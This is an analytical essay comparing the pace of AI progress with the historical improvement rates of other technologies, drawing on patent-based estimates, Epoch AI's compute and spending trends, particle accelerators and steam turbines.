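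Some now also claim that AI progress is accelerating. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report on its investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. METR, where Cotra works, evaluates AI models. Anthropic meets this threshold if capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

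A doubling of pace has a precedent in computing, where k more than tripled in Nordhaus's data, from 0.22 in 1975–1985 to 0.74 in the following decade. If Cotra is right, the cause is different for AI, because AI is doing much of the work of improving itself.

### The argument as a whole

Supporters of the claim can point to the price of a fixed capability, the size of training runs and the revenue of the leading companies, which all change by multiples each year, while most technologies change by percentages. At 13x a year, the price of a fixed capability would fall about 2,200-fold in three years, whereas solar modules became about 280 times cheaper in the 43 years from 1976.

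How long a fast pace lasts also matters. The cost of sequencing fell tenfold a year for only two years, and 4.3x a year over its best five. For AI, Roodman and Bye find a rate of 13x a year since 2023, and coarser evidence extends the trend back to late 2021. Growth in the volume of sequencing also slowed. Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, estimated that the world's output of sequence data had been doubling about every seven months. *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*, a report on the public archives, puts the doubling time of the raw data stored there at 20.6 months by October 2015, or 1.5x a year. Most sequence data never reached the archives, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the cost per genome also fell much more slowly after 2012.

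The measures share some causes, however, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent measures would be. A better chip makes an existing model cheaper to run and a larger one cheaper to train. Larger training runs in turn produce much of the gain in capability that brings in revenue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5x to 10x a year, and attributes the fall to a combination of hardware, algorithms and economic forces.

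### Expansion and improvement

Epoch's 2024 comparison uses totals for all four of its series, so it avoids the common mistake of comparing a total with a ratio. Epoch also described the older cases as "technological expansions", which is what the figures measure. They don't measure how much more a dollar bought each year, though readers who cite them as proof of rapid improvement tend to assume they do.

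A technology can expand without improving. Solar capacity grew 1.5x a year from 2001 to 2010, although module prices stopped falling for part of that period. In sequencing, expansion and improvement happened together. After the new machines arrived, the cost per genome at the US centres fell 2.7x a year from October 2007 to April 2015, or 2.0x a year if the count starts in October 2008. If those centres are typical, cheaper sequencing accounts for more than half of the continuous growth in genomes sequenced.

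In Epoch's projection for AI, most of the growth in training compute comes from expansion. Epoch projected a 5,000-fold increase from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, to the largest run of 2030. More energy-efficient chips would contribute a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic a factor of 2 and longer training a factor of 3. The remaining factor of about 200 has to come from more power, which would rise from 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts for the largest run. In continuous rates, the total is 1.42 a year, of which 0.35 comes from better chips and arithmetic, 0.18 from longer runs and 0.89 from more power. Only about a quarter of the growth is therefore improvement in the technology, though the split would be different in dollars.

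The comparison also sets the largest single AI projects, each run by one company, against three series that cover whole economies or the whole world. Epoch's 3.3x a year for genomes, for instance, is equivalent to the seven-month doubling that Stephens and colleagues found for worldwide output, when nearly 1,000 centres in 55 countries had high-throughput sequencing machines.

The largest project in an industry can grow faster than the industry for years by taking a bigger share of it. In Epoch's projection, the power used by the largest AI training run grows about 2.4x a year to 2030, while the power capacity of all American AI data centres grows about 1.5x a year, on assumptions Epoch thought conservative. AI's lead over genomics narrows if genomics is also measured by its largest project instead of the world total. Stephens and colleagues mention one project that had collected hundreds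 of human genomes by 2012 and another that had collected more than 60,000 exomes, the protein-coding parts of the genome, by 2015. That is growth of about 4x a year, the same as AI's. This comparison is generous to genomics, because an exome is a small fraction of a genome and the second project pooled other groups' data.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that expansion on this scale is itself unusual, but this supports a different claim, that the AI industry is growing faster than earlier industries did. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A 6-gigawatt training run would draw more than 1% of the electricity that the United States generates on average, and several times as much as a large aluminium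 smelter. Defenders can argue that companies would be unlikely to multiply their spending 90-fold in three years on a technology that was not improving. They can also cite Wright's law, under which output that grows this fast should cut costs quickly even at an ordinary learning rate.

### What the claim requires

AI is improving faster than any earlier technology only if its rates of improvement are still the fastest after the effect of spending is removed. Most of the growth in training compute may come from higher spending. The price of a fixed capability is better evidence, because it is a price per unit and doesn't rise or fall merely because customers buy more. Subsidies can still lower it, however. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye, objected that investors cover the losses of AI companies, so part of the price fall may be investors' money passed on to users.

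The measures also have to be comparable. A lumen-hour was the same amount of light in 1800 as in 1992, and the claim depends on a benchmark score similarly representing a fixed amount of useful work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the estimated fall in AI prices depends on how it is measured. For 2025 to 2026, the methods that statistical agencies apply to software show the price falling by only 1.1x a year. Adjusted for model quality, it fell by 2.1x a year (k = 0.73). The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens. If 2.1x is the right figure for historical comparison, AI is getting cheaper about as fast as computing did between 1985 and 1995.

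## The claim that AI's rates lie within the historical range

Comparing AI with a few famous technologies doesn't show how it ranks among technologies in general. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT have collected records of how dozens of technologies improved, and the MIT group has used patents to estimate rates for nearly all the others. In their data, exponential improvement is common, and AI as a whole ranks near the top but not first.

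### Exponential improvement is ordinary

Nagy and colleagues studied 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. All of them behaved in roughly the same way, although the exponential fits range from very good to rather poor. Information technologies are therefore "not special" in the form of their curve, but they improve faster. The researchers dispute Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that the example of information technology had confused everyone about it.

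The same team measured how predictable each technology was. For each year in a record, they fitted the competing laws to the earlier data alone and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Across the 37,745 resulting forecast errors, the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws.

So a straight line on a logarithmic chart is no sign that AI is unusual. Only the slope, k, could set AI apart.

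The sample leans towards successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, and technologies that failed early leave no such record. Typical rates of improvement across all technologies are probably lower than those in the sample.

### Thirty measured technologies

Magee and colleagues measured performance as well as cost. Their unit is the technology domain, meaning all the artifacts that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but they form three domains because they rely on different science. Across the 28 domains, k ranges from about 0.03 to 0.65.

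*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the underlying data and adds two domains, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. It fits each rate using only record-breaking products, and only data from after 1976 where the series is long enough.

| Rank of 30 | Technology | Figure of merit | Years of data | k | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
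| 1 | Optical telecommunication | Bandwidth times distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 1.92x |
| 2 | Wireless telecommunication | Data rate | 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 1.66x |
| 3 | Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Resolution and speed, per dollar | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 1.61x |
| 4 | Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 1.54x |
| 7 | Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 1.44x |
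| 9 | Electronic computation | Computations per second | 1943–2007 | 0.330 | 1.39x |
| 11 | Genome sequencing | Bases per dollar | 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 1.34x |
| 19 | Passenger aircraft | Passenger-miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 0.122 | 1.13x |
| 20 | Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 1.10x |
| 24 | Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 1.07x |
| 27 | Incandescent lamps | Light per dollar | 1883–1990 | 0.045 | 1.05x |
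| 30 | Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 1.01x |

The median domain improved 1.16x a year. Ten domains had a k above 0.3. Eight of them carry, store or process information or produce medical images, and the other two are 3D printing and LED lamps.

The list mixes per-unit measures, such as bandwidth per dollar, with measures that can rise because someone built a bigger system, such as the data rate of a wireless link and the number of transistors on a chip.

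Each rate on the list is also an average over many years, so some technologies have at times improved faster than the highest rate listed. The genome data stop in 2004, before the arrival of machines that cut costs tenfold a year. In Nordhaus's data, computing had a k of 0.74 from 1985 to 1995, which is higher than the long-run average of any domain on the list. AI could therefore exceed all 30 averages for a few years without improving faster than earlier technologies did in their best years.

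### Why information technologies improve faster

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, offer an explanation for the order of the ranking. Engineers improve a product by changing its parts, and a change to one part often forces changes to others. Let n be the average number of parts that a change affects, counting the part itself. In the model that Basnet and Magee start from, C is the unit cost relative to its starting value, m is the number of attempts at improvement, and B is a constant:

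dC/dm = −B·C^(n+1)

The solution is C = (1 + nBm)^(−1/n), so after many attempts the cost falls in proportion to m^(−1/n). This is Wright's law with attempts in place of output and b = 1/n. If the number of attempts grows exponentially at a rate K, Sahal's formula gives

k = K/n

A technology in which each change affects five parts improves a fifth as fast as one whose parts engineers can change independently. Basnet and Magee's fuller version adds a scaling factor for each technology. In that version, K is the growth of usable ideas across all science and engineering, and it is the same for every technology.

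Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from one another. Engines and motors handle a lot of power, which creates side effects that designers have to manage. To test whether interactions between parts slow improvement, Basnet and Magee searched the patents of 27 domains for six words that signal conflicts between parts. Domains with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate k and the inverse of the word count. Interactions, measured this way, account for only about a third of the variation in k.

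If this account is right, software should be among the fastest-improving technologies because few physical constraints link its parts, and AI would improve quickly for the same reason that chips do.

Magee and colleagues found that time predicted performance better than patents did. For chips, they also tried production and revenue as measures of effort. The choice of measure changed the exponent linking performance to effort but not k, the rate at which performance improves over time. They acknowledge in their working paper that experience curves may still suit a single design made in a single factory.

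If a technology's rate of improvement, k, is steady and largely independent of effort, any industry would find it hard to speed up its technology by spending more. This is directly relevant to AI, but these researchers had no AI data series to test.

### How researchers estimate a rate from patents

Researchers have measured improvement rates for few technologies. Anuraag Singh, who led the largest patent study, told MIT News that in software and clinical medicine such measurements "have rarely, if ever, been made". The MIT group therefore looked for a proxy in patents.

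In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) compared ten characteristics of the patents in each of the 28 domains with the measured rates of improvement. A measure combining the patents' importance with how quickly others used them had a correlation of 0.76 with those rates. Triulzi, Magee and a colleague later replaced citation counts with a measure of each patent's position in the whole citation network.

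Every patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on. If each patent is a point and each citation is an arrow, the US patent system is a network of more than 6 million points and about 85 million arrows. The arrows never form a loop because patents cite only earlier work.

A patent's centrality is the number of citation chains that pass through it, which equals the number leading in multiplied by the number leading out. If six chains connect a patent to older inventions and five connect it to newer ones, its centrality is 30. A patent scores high only if it draws on a lot of earlier work and contributes to a lot of later work, whereas a citation count measures only the later use. Researchers devised the measure to trace the line of publications that led to the discovery of DNA.

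Raw centrality partly reflects habits of citation. Some fields cite more than others, most patents favour their own field, and old patents have had longer to attract citations. The researchers correct for this by building 1,000 artificial networks with the same patents but shuffled citations. Each shuffle preserves the number of citations between every pair of groups, where a group is one patent class in one year. They then compute

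z = (actual centrality − average centrality in the shuffled networks) / standard deviation in the shuffled networks

A positive z means that the patent is more central than expected from the citation habits of its field and year. The method then ranks each patent by z among those granted in the same year and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. New patents have had no time to collect citations, so one version of the method gives each patent the average score of the patents it cites.

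The last step is a regression trained on the 30 measured domains. As Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) state it in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, the estimate is

k = exp(6.22·μ − 4.97)·exp(σ²/2)

where μ is the average normalized centrality of the domain's patents and σ is its standard deviation. The second factor is a small correction, about 1.12 for most of the 30 domains. A μ of 0.5 then gives a k of 0.17, or 1.19x a year.

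Centrality explains 63% of the variation in the logarithm of k (R² = 0.63). The method's developers repeatedly trained the regression on 15 randomly chosen domains and tested it on the other 15. Of the patent measures they tried, normalized centrality gave the highest and most stable correlation, and adding more measures hardly improved the estimates.

### Rates for 1,757 technologies

Singh and colleagues applied the method to almost the whole US patent system, which they divided into 1,757 domains. Their estimates of k range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, with a mean of 19.19%, equivalent to a 1.21x improvement each year. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% by less than 25%. Integrated circuits improve more slowly than 201 other domains, about one in nine. The 20 fastest domains are all software. The number of patents in a domain has little connection with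 its rate of improvement.

The version published in 2021 changed the details but not the pattern. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a range from 2%, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 216%, for a kind of information exchange system. It also gives two rates for integrated circuits, 36.5% in a chart and 42% in a quotation from Magee. The first is close to the measured k of 0.363 and the second to the ordinary yearly growth of Moore's law, so the article probably mixes the two notations. According to the article, the researchers founded a company, TechNext, to develop the forecasts and applied for a patent on the method, so they have a commercial interest in its accuracy.

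### AI in the patent estimates

Rezazadegan and colleagues applied the method to AI. Earlier studies had mostly counted AI patents, which measures activity instead of improvement. Their paper illustrates the difference with wind turbines, which have more patents than MRI (2,493 against 1,769) even though MRI improves faster (1.61x a year against 1.10x).

Deciding which patents concern AI is difficult. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compares four definitions, one using keywords, one using a science-based criterion and two using the schemes of patent bodies. Rezazadegan and colleagues first used the scheme of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), but many of the most central patents it returned had little to do with the AI methods in question. They switched to a stricter definition, which counted a patent if it belonged to an AI class, if it belonged to a related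 class and contained an AI keyword, or if it contained three AI keywords. They searched only abstracts and claims, because many patents mention AI as background without using it.

This left 19,978 US patents granted up to September 2020. More than 87% of them also appear in a set that the US patent office compiled independently.

The paper gives each rate as a bare number, such as 1.96 for natural language generation. Rezazadegan and colleagues define this number as the exponent, k, in the same equation that Singh and colleagues use, so 1.96 means a 7.1x improvement a year.

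| AI field | Kind | k | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | Application | 1.96 | 7.1x |
| Predictive analytics | Application | 1.38 | 4.0x |
| Dialogue | Application | 1.20 | 3.3x |
| Sentiment analysis | Application | 1.15 | 3.2x |
| Rule-based machine learning | Technique | 0.92 | 2.5x |
| Multi-task learning | Technique | 0.86 | 2.4x |
| Logic programming | Technique | 0.73 | 2.1x |
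| Speech processing | Application | 0.72 | 2.1x |
| Meta-learning | Technique | 0.69 | 2.0x |
| Robotics | Application | 0.59 | 1.8x |
| Computer vision | Application | 0.47 | 1.6x |
| Signal separation | Application | 0.27 | 1.3x |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Application | 0.10 | 1.1x |

The fastest-improving AI technique is rule-based machine learning, which finds many local rules in a dataset instead of one model for all of it. Neural networks and deep learning, the methods behind today's language models, improve more slowly than the average AI technique. Rezazadegan and colleagues call this perhaps their most striking result.

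They explain the order of the applications partly by the data each one processes. Language processing improves faster than speech processing, which improves faster than vision, because text is simpler than speech and speech is simpler than images and video. Robotics lags because it involves physical parts, which is consistent with Basnet and Magee's argument about interactions.

AI as a whole ranks second when compared with the 30 measured domains, behind only optical telecommunication. Its k must therefore lie between 0.504 (wireless) and 0.651 (optical telecommunication), equivalent to an improvement of 1.7x to 1.9x a year. This is the most direct support for placing AI within the historical range.

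### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has measured the k that these estimates are meant to predict. Rezazadegan and colleagues say that AI has no agreed measure of performance, since accuracy, speed, energy use, bias and ease of explanation all matter and many are hard to quantify. They acknowledge this makes their results difficult to validate. They mainly check whether the ranking fits general principles about what makes technologies improve, and those principles come from the same MIT group's earlier work.

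Triulzi and Magee print both the measured k and the k estimated from patents for the 30 measured domains, so the estimates can be checked directly. The estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two in nine of the 30, even though the regression was fitted to these domains. The estimated k is 0.375 for optical telecommunication and 0.124 for genome sequencing, while the measured values are 0.651 and 0.293. The most relevant error is for electronic computation, where the measured k is 0.33, or improvement of 1.4x a year, but the estimate is 1.02, or 2.8x a year.

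The formula's error for computing matters because AI resembles computing more than it resembles corn or magnets. If the formula overstates AI's k by as much as it overstates computing's, AI as a whole improves only about 1.2x a year. If it understates AI's k by as much as it understates sequencing's, AI improves 3.3x to 4.7x a year. The method doesn't show which of these cases applies, and AI's rate falls within the measured range in only some of them.

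The second-place ranking also compares AI's estimated rate with the measured rates of all the other technologies. If the ranking used estimated rates for every technology, computing would move far ahead of AI.

The highest estimates are the least reliable. Average centrality in the 30 training domains runs from 0.265 for milling machines to 0.782 for computing, and the second highest is only 0.675. A k of 1.96 requires a centrality of about 0.9, well above that range. The formula also puts centrality (μ) in an exponent, and the resulting k in another, so raising μ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the estimate from 1.8x a year to 8.2x. A modest error in the centrality of language patents could therefore change the estimated rate several-fold. The same problem affects Singh and colleagues' fastest software domains, whose estimated k is more than three times the highest measured in the training set.

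Patents also miss much of AI. Rezazadegan and colleagues note that patents typically lag behind the technology because applications take time to evaluate, and that researchers usually post new AI methods as preprints before presenting them at conferences. Nobody patented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, although Google did patent the transformer, the design behind current language models. Meta released its Llama models and the PyTorch software library openly. US and European law also restrict patents on abstract ideas. Rezazadegan and colleagues conclude that their results describe industrial AI more than AI research.

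Even the patents they did find may be a poor guide to today's leading models. By WIPO's count, 49% of AI patents mention computer vision. If their sample is similar, AI's overall rate mostly reflects cameras and image recognition. That rate is indeed much closer to the rate for vision (0.47) than to the rate for text generation (1.96). AI patents also usually apply AI to some other technology, which may be why they are central.

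### The case for the historical range

The patent method has one notable success. Using data that end two years before the release of ChatGPT, it ranks text generation first among AI applications, even though so much language research was never patented that the method could have missed it.

The estimate for AI as a whole is more reliable than those for its fastest branches because it requires little extrapolation. It implies an average centrality of about 0.7, close to that of 3D printing, memory chips and wireless telecommunication.

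The records that people usually compare with AI omit most software. Anyone who says that AI improves faster than every earlier technology has to assume that no unmeasured technology was faster. If Singh and colleagues are even roughly right, some two hundred domains improve faster than chips. Almost nobody outside those specialties has noticed, because a narrow piece of network software, for example, can improve very quickly without changing daily life. The argument holds even if the estimates are inexact, as long as some of these domains really are fast.

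Direct measurements of AI only partly fit these ranges. The 13x yearly fall in price that Roodman and Bye found corresponds to a k of 2.56, about four times the highest of the 30 measured averages and above Singh and colleagues' highest estimate. A fall of 5x to 10x a year, or a k of 1.6 to 2.3, is above every measured average but roughly within the estimates for software. Zhu's quality-adjusted 2.1x is just above the rate for optical telecommunication. The claim is therefore much easier to defend for AI as a broad field than for the falling price of language models.

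*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses an index of the state of the art in machine learning instead of patent centrality. The index grew exponentially at a roughly constant rate over long periods, as did benchmarks, patents and publications. Technologies in Nagy and colleagues' data usually improved in the same way. Patents and publications doubled every ten years (k = 0.07), while computing resources doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk attribute this fivefold difference to the contribution of researchers. Given the difference, counts of patents and publications may be a poor measure of what AI can do.

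### The ranking of deep learning

Deep learning's low rank is the hardest result to reconcile with later developments. The models whose price has fallen 13x a year and those that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are all deep neural networks, and rule-based machine learning has produced nothing comparable.

Rezazadegan and colleagues stand by the estimate because their figure covers deep learning as a technique, while its uses in language and vision are counted under those applications. This partly resolves the contradiction, because text generation, the most successful use of deep learning, is at the top of their table. But an investor who followed the ranking of techniques would have avoided deep learning, the technique that made text generation succeed.

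Their other reason is the amount of computation deep learning needs. They cited a calculation by Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, and others that improving a deep learning model's performance n-fold takes about n⁹ times as much computation in practice. Doubling performance would then take about 512 times as much. Since chips improve far more slowly, Rezazadegan and colleagues expected a shortage of computing power to limit deep learning, and suggested combining it with rule-based methods.

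The calculation can be applied to the actual growth in training compute. If compute grows 4x a year, its k is 1.39, and a ninth of that is 0.15. Without better methods, performance in this sense would grow about 1.17x a year, almost exactly the median of the 30 measured domains. So deep learning could be an average technology by this measure and still make rapid visible progress, as long as someone keeps paying for the compute.

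Companies kept spending on deep learning. Rezazadegan and colleagues cited the training cost of GPT-3, about $4.6 million, as a sign of how expensive it had become. Anthropic alone spent roughly two thousand times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The paper also claims that outside spending can't speed up a technology whose own rate of improvement is low. Either deep learning's rate was never low and the estimate based on patents was too low, or the claim is wrong and spending accounts for much of the progress since 2020.

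## The claim that AI's growth is mostly growth in spending

The computation used to train the largest AI models grows about fivefold a year. In the historical records, only the cost of DNA sequencing changed faster, and only for about two years. But a company can increase training compute just by buying more chips. On one view, the largest training runs are therefore comparable to particle accelerators and power stations, which also grew enormously while governments and utilities were willing to pay for bigger ones. People who hold this view can accept that AI technology improves, but they object to comparing a growth rate that comes mostly from bigger budgets with the rate at which lamps or solar panels got cheaper.

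Epoch AI agrees that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 comes from increased spending.

### The record of training compute

Before 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, which means it grew 1.3x to 1.6x a year. Moore's law alone would have given researchers about that much growth on a constant budget.

Growth since then has been far faster. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train in 2012. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a billionfold increase in less than 13 years, or 5.1x a year.

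Trends fitted to many models give similar rates. Epoch AI found growth of 4.1x a year for notable models from 2010 to May 2024, and 5.3x a year for models that were among the ten largest at their release. Growth among the largest slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018, or 3.3x if the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 whose training was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5x a year for leading language models since 2020.

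Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown supports the argument about spending. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10²² operations, a training run required paying for a large dedicated cluster.

### Separating money from technology

Epoch's figures make it possible to separate spending from what each dollar buys. Training costs grow 3.5x a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49x a year. Multiplying the two gives

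3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the 5x that Epoch measures directly. In continuous rates, spending contributes ln 3.5 = 1.25 and chips contribute ln 1.49 = 0.40, for a total of 1.65. Spending therefore accounts for 76% of the growth, or roughly three quarters.

The rates cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck. The 5x starts in 2020, but the 1.49x is an average that starts only in 2023. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Still, the conclusion would hold even if the 1.49x were fairly far off. Spending would account for 84% of a fivefold yearly growth if performance per dollar had risen 1.3x a year since 2020, and for 71% if it had risen 1.6x a year.

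Epoch AI has also divided the growth by physical cause, using an older sample in which compute grew 4.2x a year. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69x a year, the length of a run 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These multiply to only 3.6x because Epoch lacks some of the figures for many models. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips.

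Faster chips also tend to cost more, so not all of that 27% is improvement per dollar. Longer runs cost money too, since a chip training one model can't do other work. Runs also can't keep lengthening at this pace. If a 100-day run became 1.53x longer each year, it would take more than two years after five increases. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to buy even more chips to keep compute growing as fast.

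Data on AI supercomputers, the clusters of chips on which developers train models, also suggest that the growth comes mostly from spending. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost doubled every 13 months. Spending therefore accounts for 69% of the growth in performance (9 divided by 13).

For the industry as a whole, growth is slower and technology contributes more. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nearly all of that growth came from extra spending, because a dollar bought little more performance than before. Since 2024, the computing power sold has grown 2.5x a year. If performance per dollar improved at its average rate of 1.49x a year over that period, spending on chips grew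 1.7x a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

| What grew | Total growth per year | Spending | Performance per dollar | Spending's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5.2x | 3.5x | 1.49x | 76% |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5x | 1.9x | 1.3x | 69% |
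| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.49x | 56% |

All three rows count hardware only. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and that gain comes on top.

### Particle accelerators

An accelerator uses electric fields to speed up particles such as protons, then crashes them into a target or into one another. Higher energies let physicists study smaller distances and create heavier particles. M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron with Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, published a chart in 1954 of accelerator energy over time. The record energy rose tenfold every six years, according to *Livingston plot*, an article in the particle physics magazine Symmetry. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) quotes a 1962 textbook in which Livingston and a co-author repeated the finding. They wrote that the outer edge of the points on a logarithmic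 scale was "remarkably close to a straight line".

A tenfold change in six years is 1.47x a year, slightly faster than Moore's law and almost the same as the recent annual gain in AI chips' performance per dollar.

No single kind of machine followed the line for long. Sessler (1988), in *New Particle Acceleration Techniques*, noted that only the outer edge of the chart was exponential, and that physicists would need new techniques to stay near it. Rossi (2019), in *Particle accelerators*, names the inventions that kept the record rising before and after 1988: phase stability, strong focusing, colliding beams and superconductivity.

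In a cyclotron, particles spiral outwards between the poles of a magnet while a voltage that alternates at a fixed frequency pushes them along. As they approach the speed of light, they fall out of step with the voltage. In the mid-1940s, physicists discovered a principle that solved this, called phase stability. If the frequency changes gradually, particles that arrive slightly early or late get a push that brings them back into step. The synchrotron used the same principle and strengthened its magnetic field as the particles gained energy. This kept the particles on one circular path, so the machine needed only a ring of magnets instead of one enormous disc.

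Strong focusing, which Livingston helped develop in 1952, made the ring cheaper. It uses magnets that alternately squeeze and spread the beam in each direction, which keeps the beam narrow overall and allows a smaller pipe and much smaller magnets. Superconducting magnets, which carry large currents without resistance, later produced stronger fields that could hold faster particles in a ring of the same size.

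Colliding beams had the largest effect on Livingston's chart. When a proton with energy E hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available to create new particles is only about

√(2mE)

where m is the energy contained in a proton's mass, about 0.00094 TeV (one TeV is a trillion electronvolts). When two protons with energy E meet head-on, all of their energy, 2E, is available. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, has a design energy of 7 TeV per beam, so its collisions would release 14 TeV. A beam striking a stationary target would need about 100,000 TeV to do the same.

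Livingston's measure is the energy of a beam striking a stationary target. The useful energy, which limits what a collision can produce, grows only with the square root of the beam energy. A tenfold rise every six years on the chart is therefore a tenfold rise in useful energy every 12 years, or 1.21x a year.

Accelerators also became much more expensive. The first cyclotron, in 1931, was about the size of a hand, cost about $25 and gave hydrogen ions an energy of 80,000 electronvolts. The LHC fills a 27-kilometre tunnel, cost more than $4 billion and was built to give each proton nearly 90 million times as much energy. After adjusting for inflation, the LHC cost roughly ten million times as much as the first cyclotron, so each dollar bought only about nine times as much beam energy. On Livingston's measure, energy rose about a trillionfold, and each dollar bought roughly 100,000 times as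 much.

Measured in logarithms, higher spending therefore accounts for almost 90% of the growth in beam energy but less than 60% of the growth on Livingston's chart. These figures are rough because the $25 leaves out the physicists' labour and CERN saved money by reusing the tunnel of an earlier collider.

For two modern proton rings, a formula separates size from better magnets more cleanly. The beam energy in TeV is about

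0.3 × B × R

where B is the strength of the magnetic field in tesla and R is the radius of the curved sections in kilometres. Better magnets raise B, while a longer tunnel raises R and mostly takes money. The LHC's design energy is 7.1 times that of the Tevatron, the American collider that held the record before it. The field is 1.9 times as strong and the radius 3.7 times as large, so about a third of the logarithmic gain came from the magnets and two thirds from the size of the ring.

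The Superconducting Super Collider, which the United States began to build in Texas, depended even more on size. Its magnets would have been weaker than the LHC's, at 6.6 tesla against 8.3, but its ring would have been 87 kilometres long. Its collisions would have reached 40 TeV, almost three times the LHC's 14. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion, and Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

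The LHC reached 7 TeV per collision in 2010 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. On Livingston's measure, that is a 3.8-fold gain in 12 years, compared with the 100-fold gain the old trend would have given.

New inventions had kept the trend going but had never put physicists far ahead of it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) finds no single jump worth more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. After superconducting magnets, no comparable invention made high energies cheap, so reaching a much higher energy required a much longer ring. Governments were the only buyers, and the discoveries brought them no income to pay for the next machine.

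### Steam turbines

Power stations are a closer precedent for AI because they earned money from what they produced. The turbine displaced the piston steam engine mainly because engineers could build it bigger. In 1903, according to *Steam Revolution* (2024), it took 49 steam engines to generate about 9 megawatts (MW) in London, or less than 0.2 MW each. A utility with more money could have bought more engines, but it would soon have run out of room for them.

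Charles Parsons built the first turbine generator in 1884. It turned 1.6% of the heat in its fuel into electricity, according to Power Magazine. The largest turbines produced about 1 MW in 1900 and 5 to 10 MW in 1910. *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) reports that coal-fired units in industrialised countries rarely exceeded 200 MW during their first fifty years, then grew to around 1,000 MW in the 1950s and 1960s. A Soviet gas-fired plant had a 1,200 MW unit by 1980. The record capacity for a single unit therefore grew about 9% a year from 1900 to 1980.

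In *Electric Utility Generating Equipment* (1990), the economist Robert Gordon reports that the average new unit in his sample of American plants grew from 118 MW in 1953 to 530 MW in 1967, or 11% a year.

Larger units cost less per megawatt, partly because of geometry. The capacity of a boiler depends on its volume, while the metal it needs depends more on its surface, which grows more slowly. Engineers used a rule of thumb:

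cost ∝ capacity^0.6

Under this rule, doubling a unit's capacity multiplies its cost by 2^0.6, or 1.52, so the cost per megawatt falls by 24%. The real savings were smaller. Gordon's statistical estimates for new plants up to the mid-1960s imply that equipment cost per megawatt fell by 10 to 13% with each doubling of a plant's capacity. For later plants, they show no saving.

Size also helped efficiency. Hotter steam at higher pressure turns more of the fuel's heat into electricity, but it requires expensive alloys, and a larger unit spreads their cost over more output. By Gordon's figures, efficiency in new plants rose from 21.7% in 1948 to 32.6% in 1963, or 2.8% a year. It then stayed there until at least 1985.

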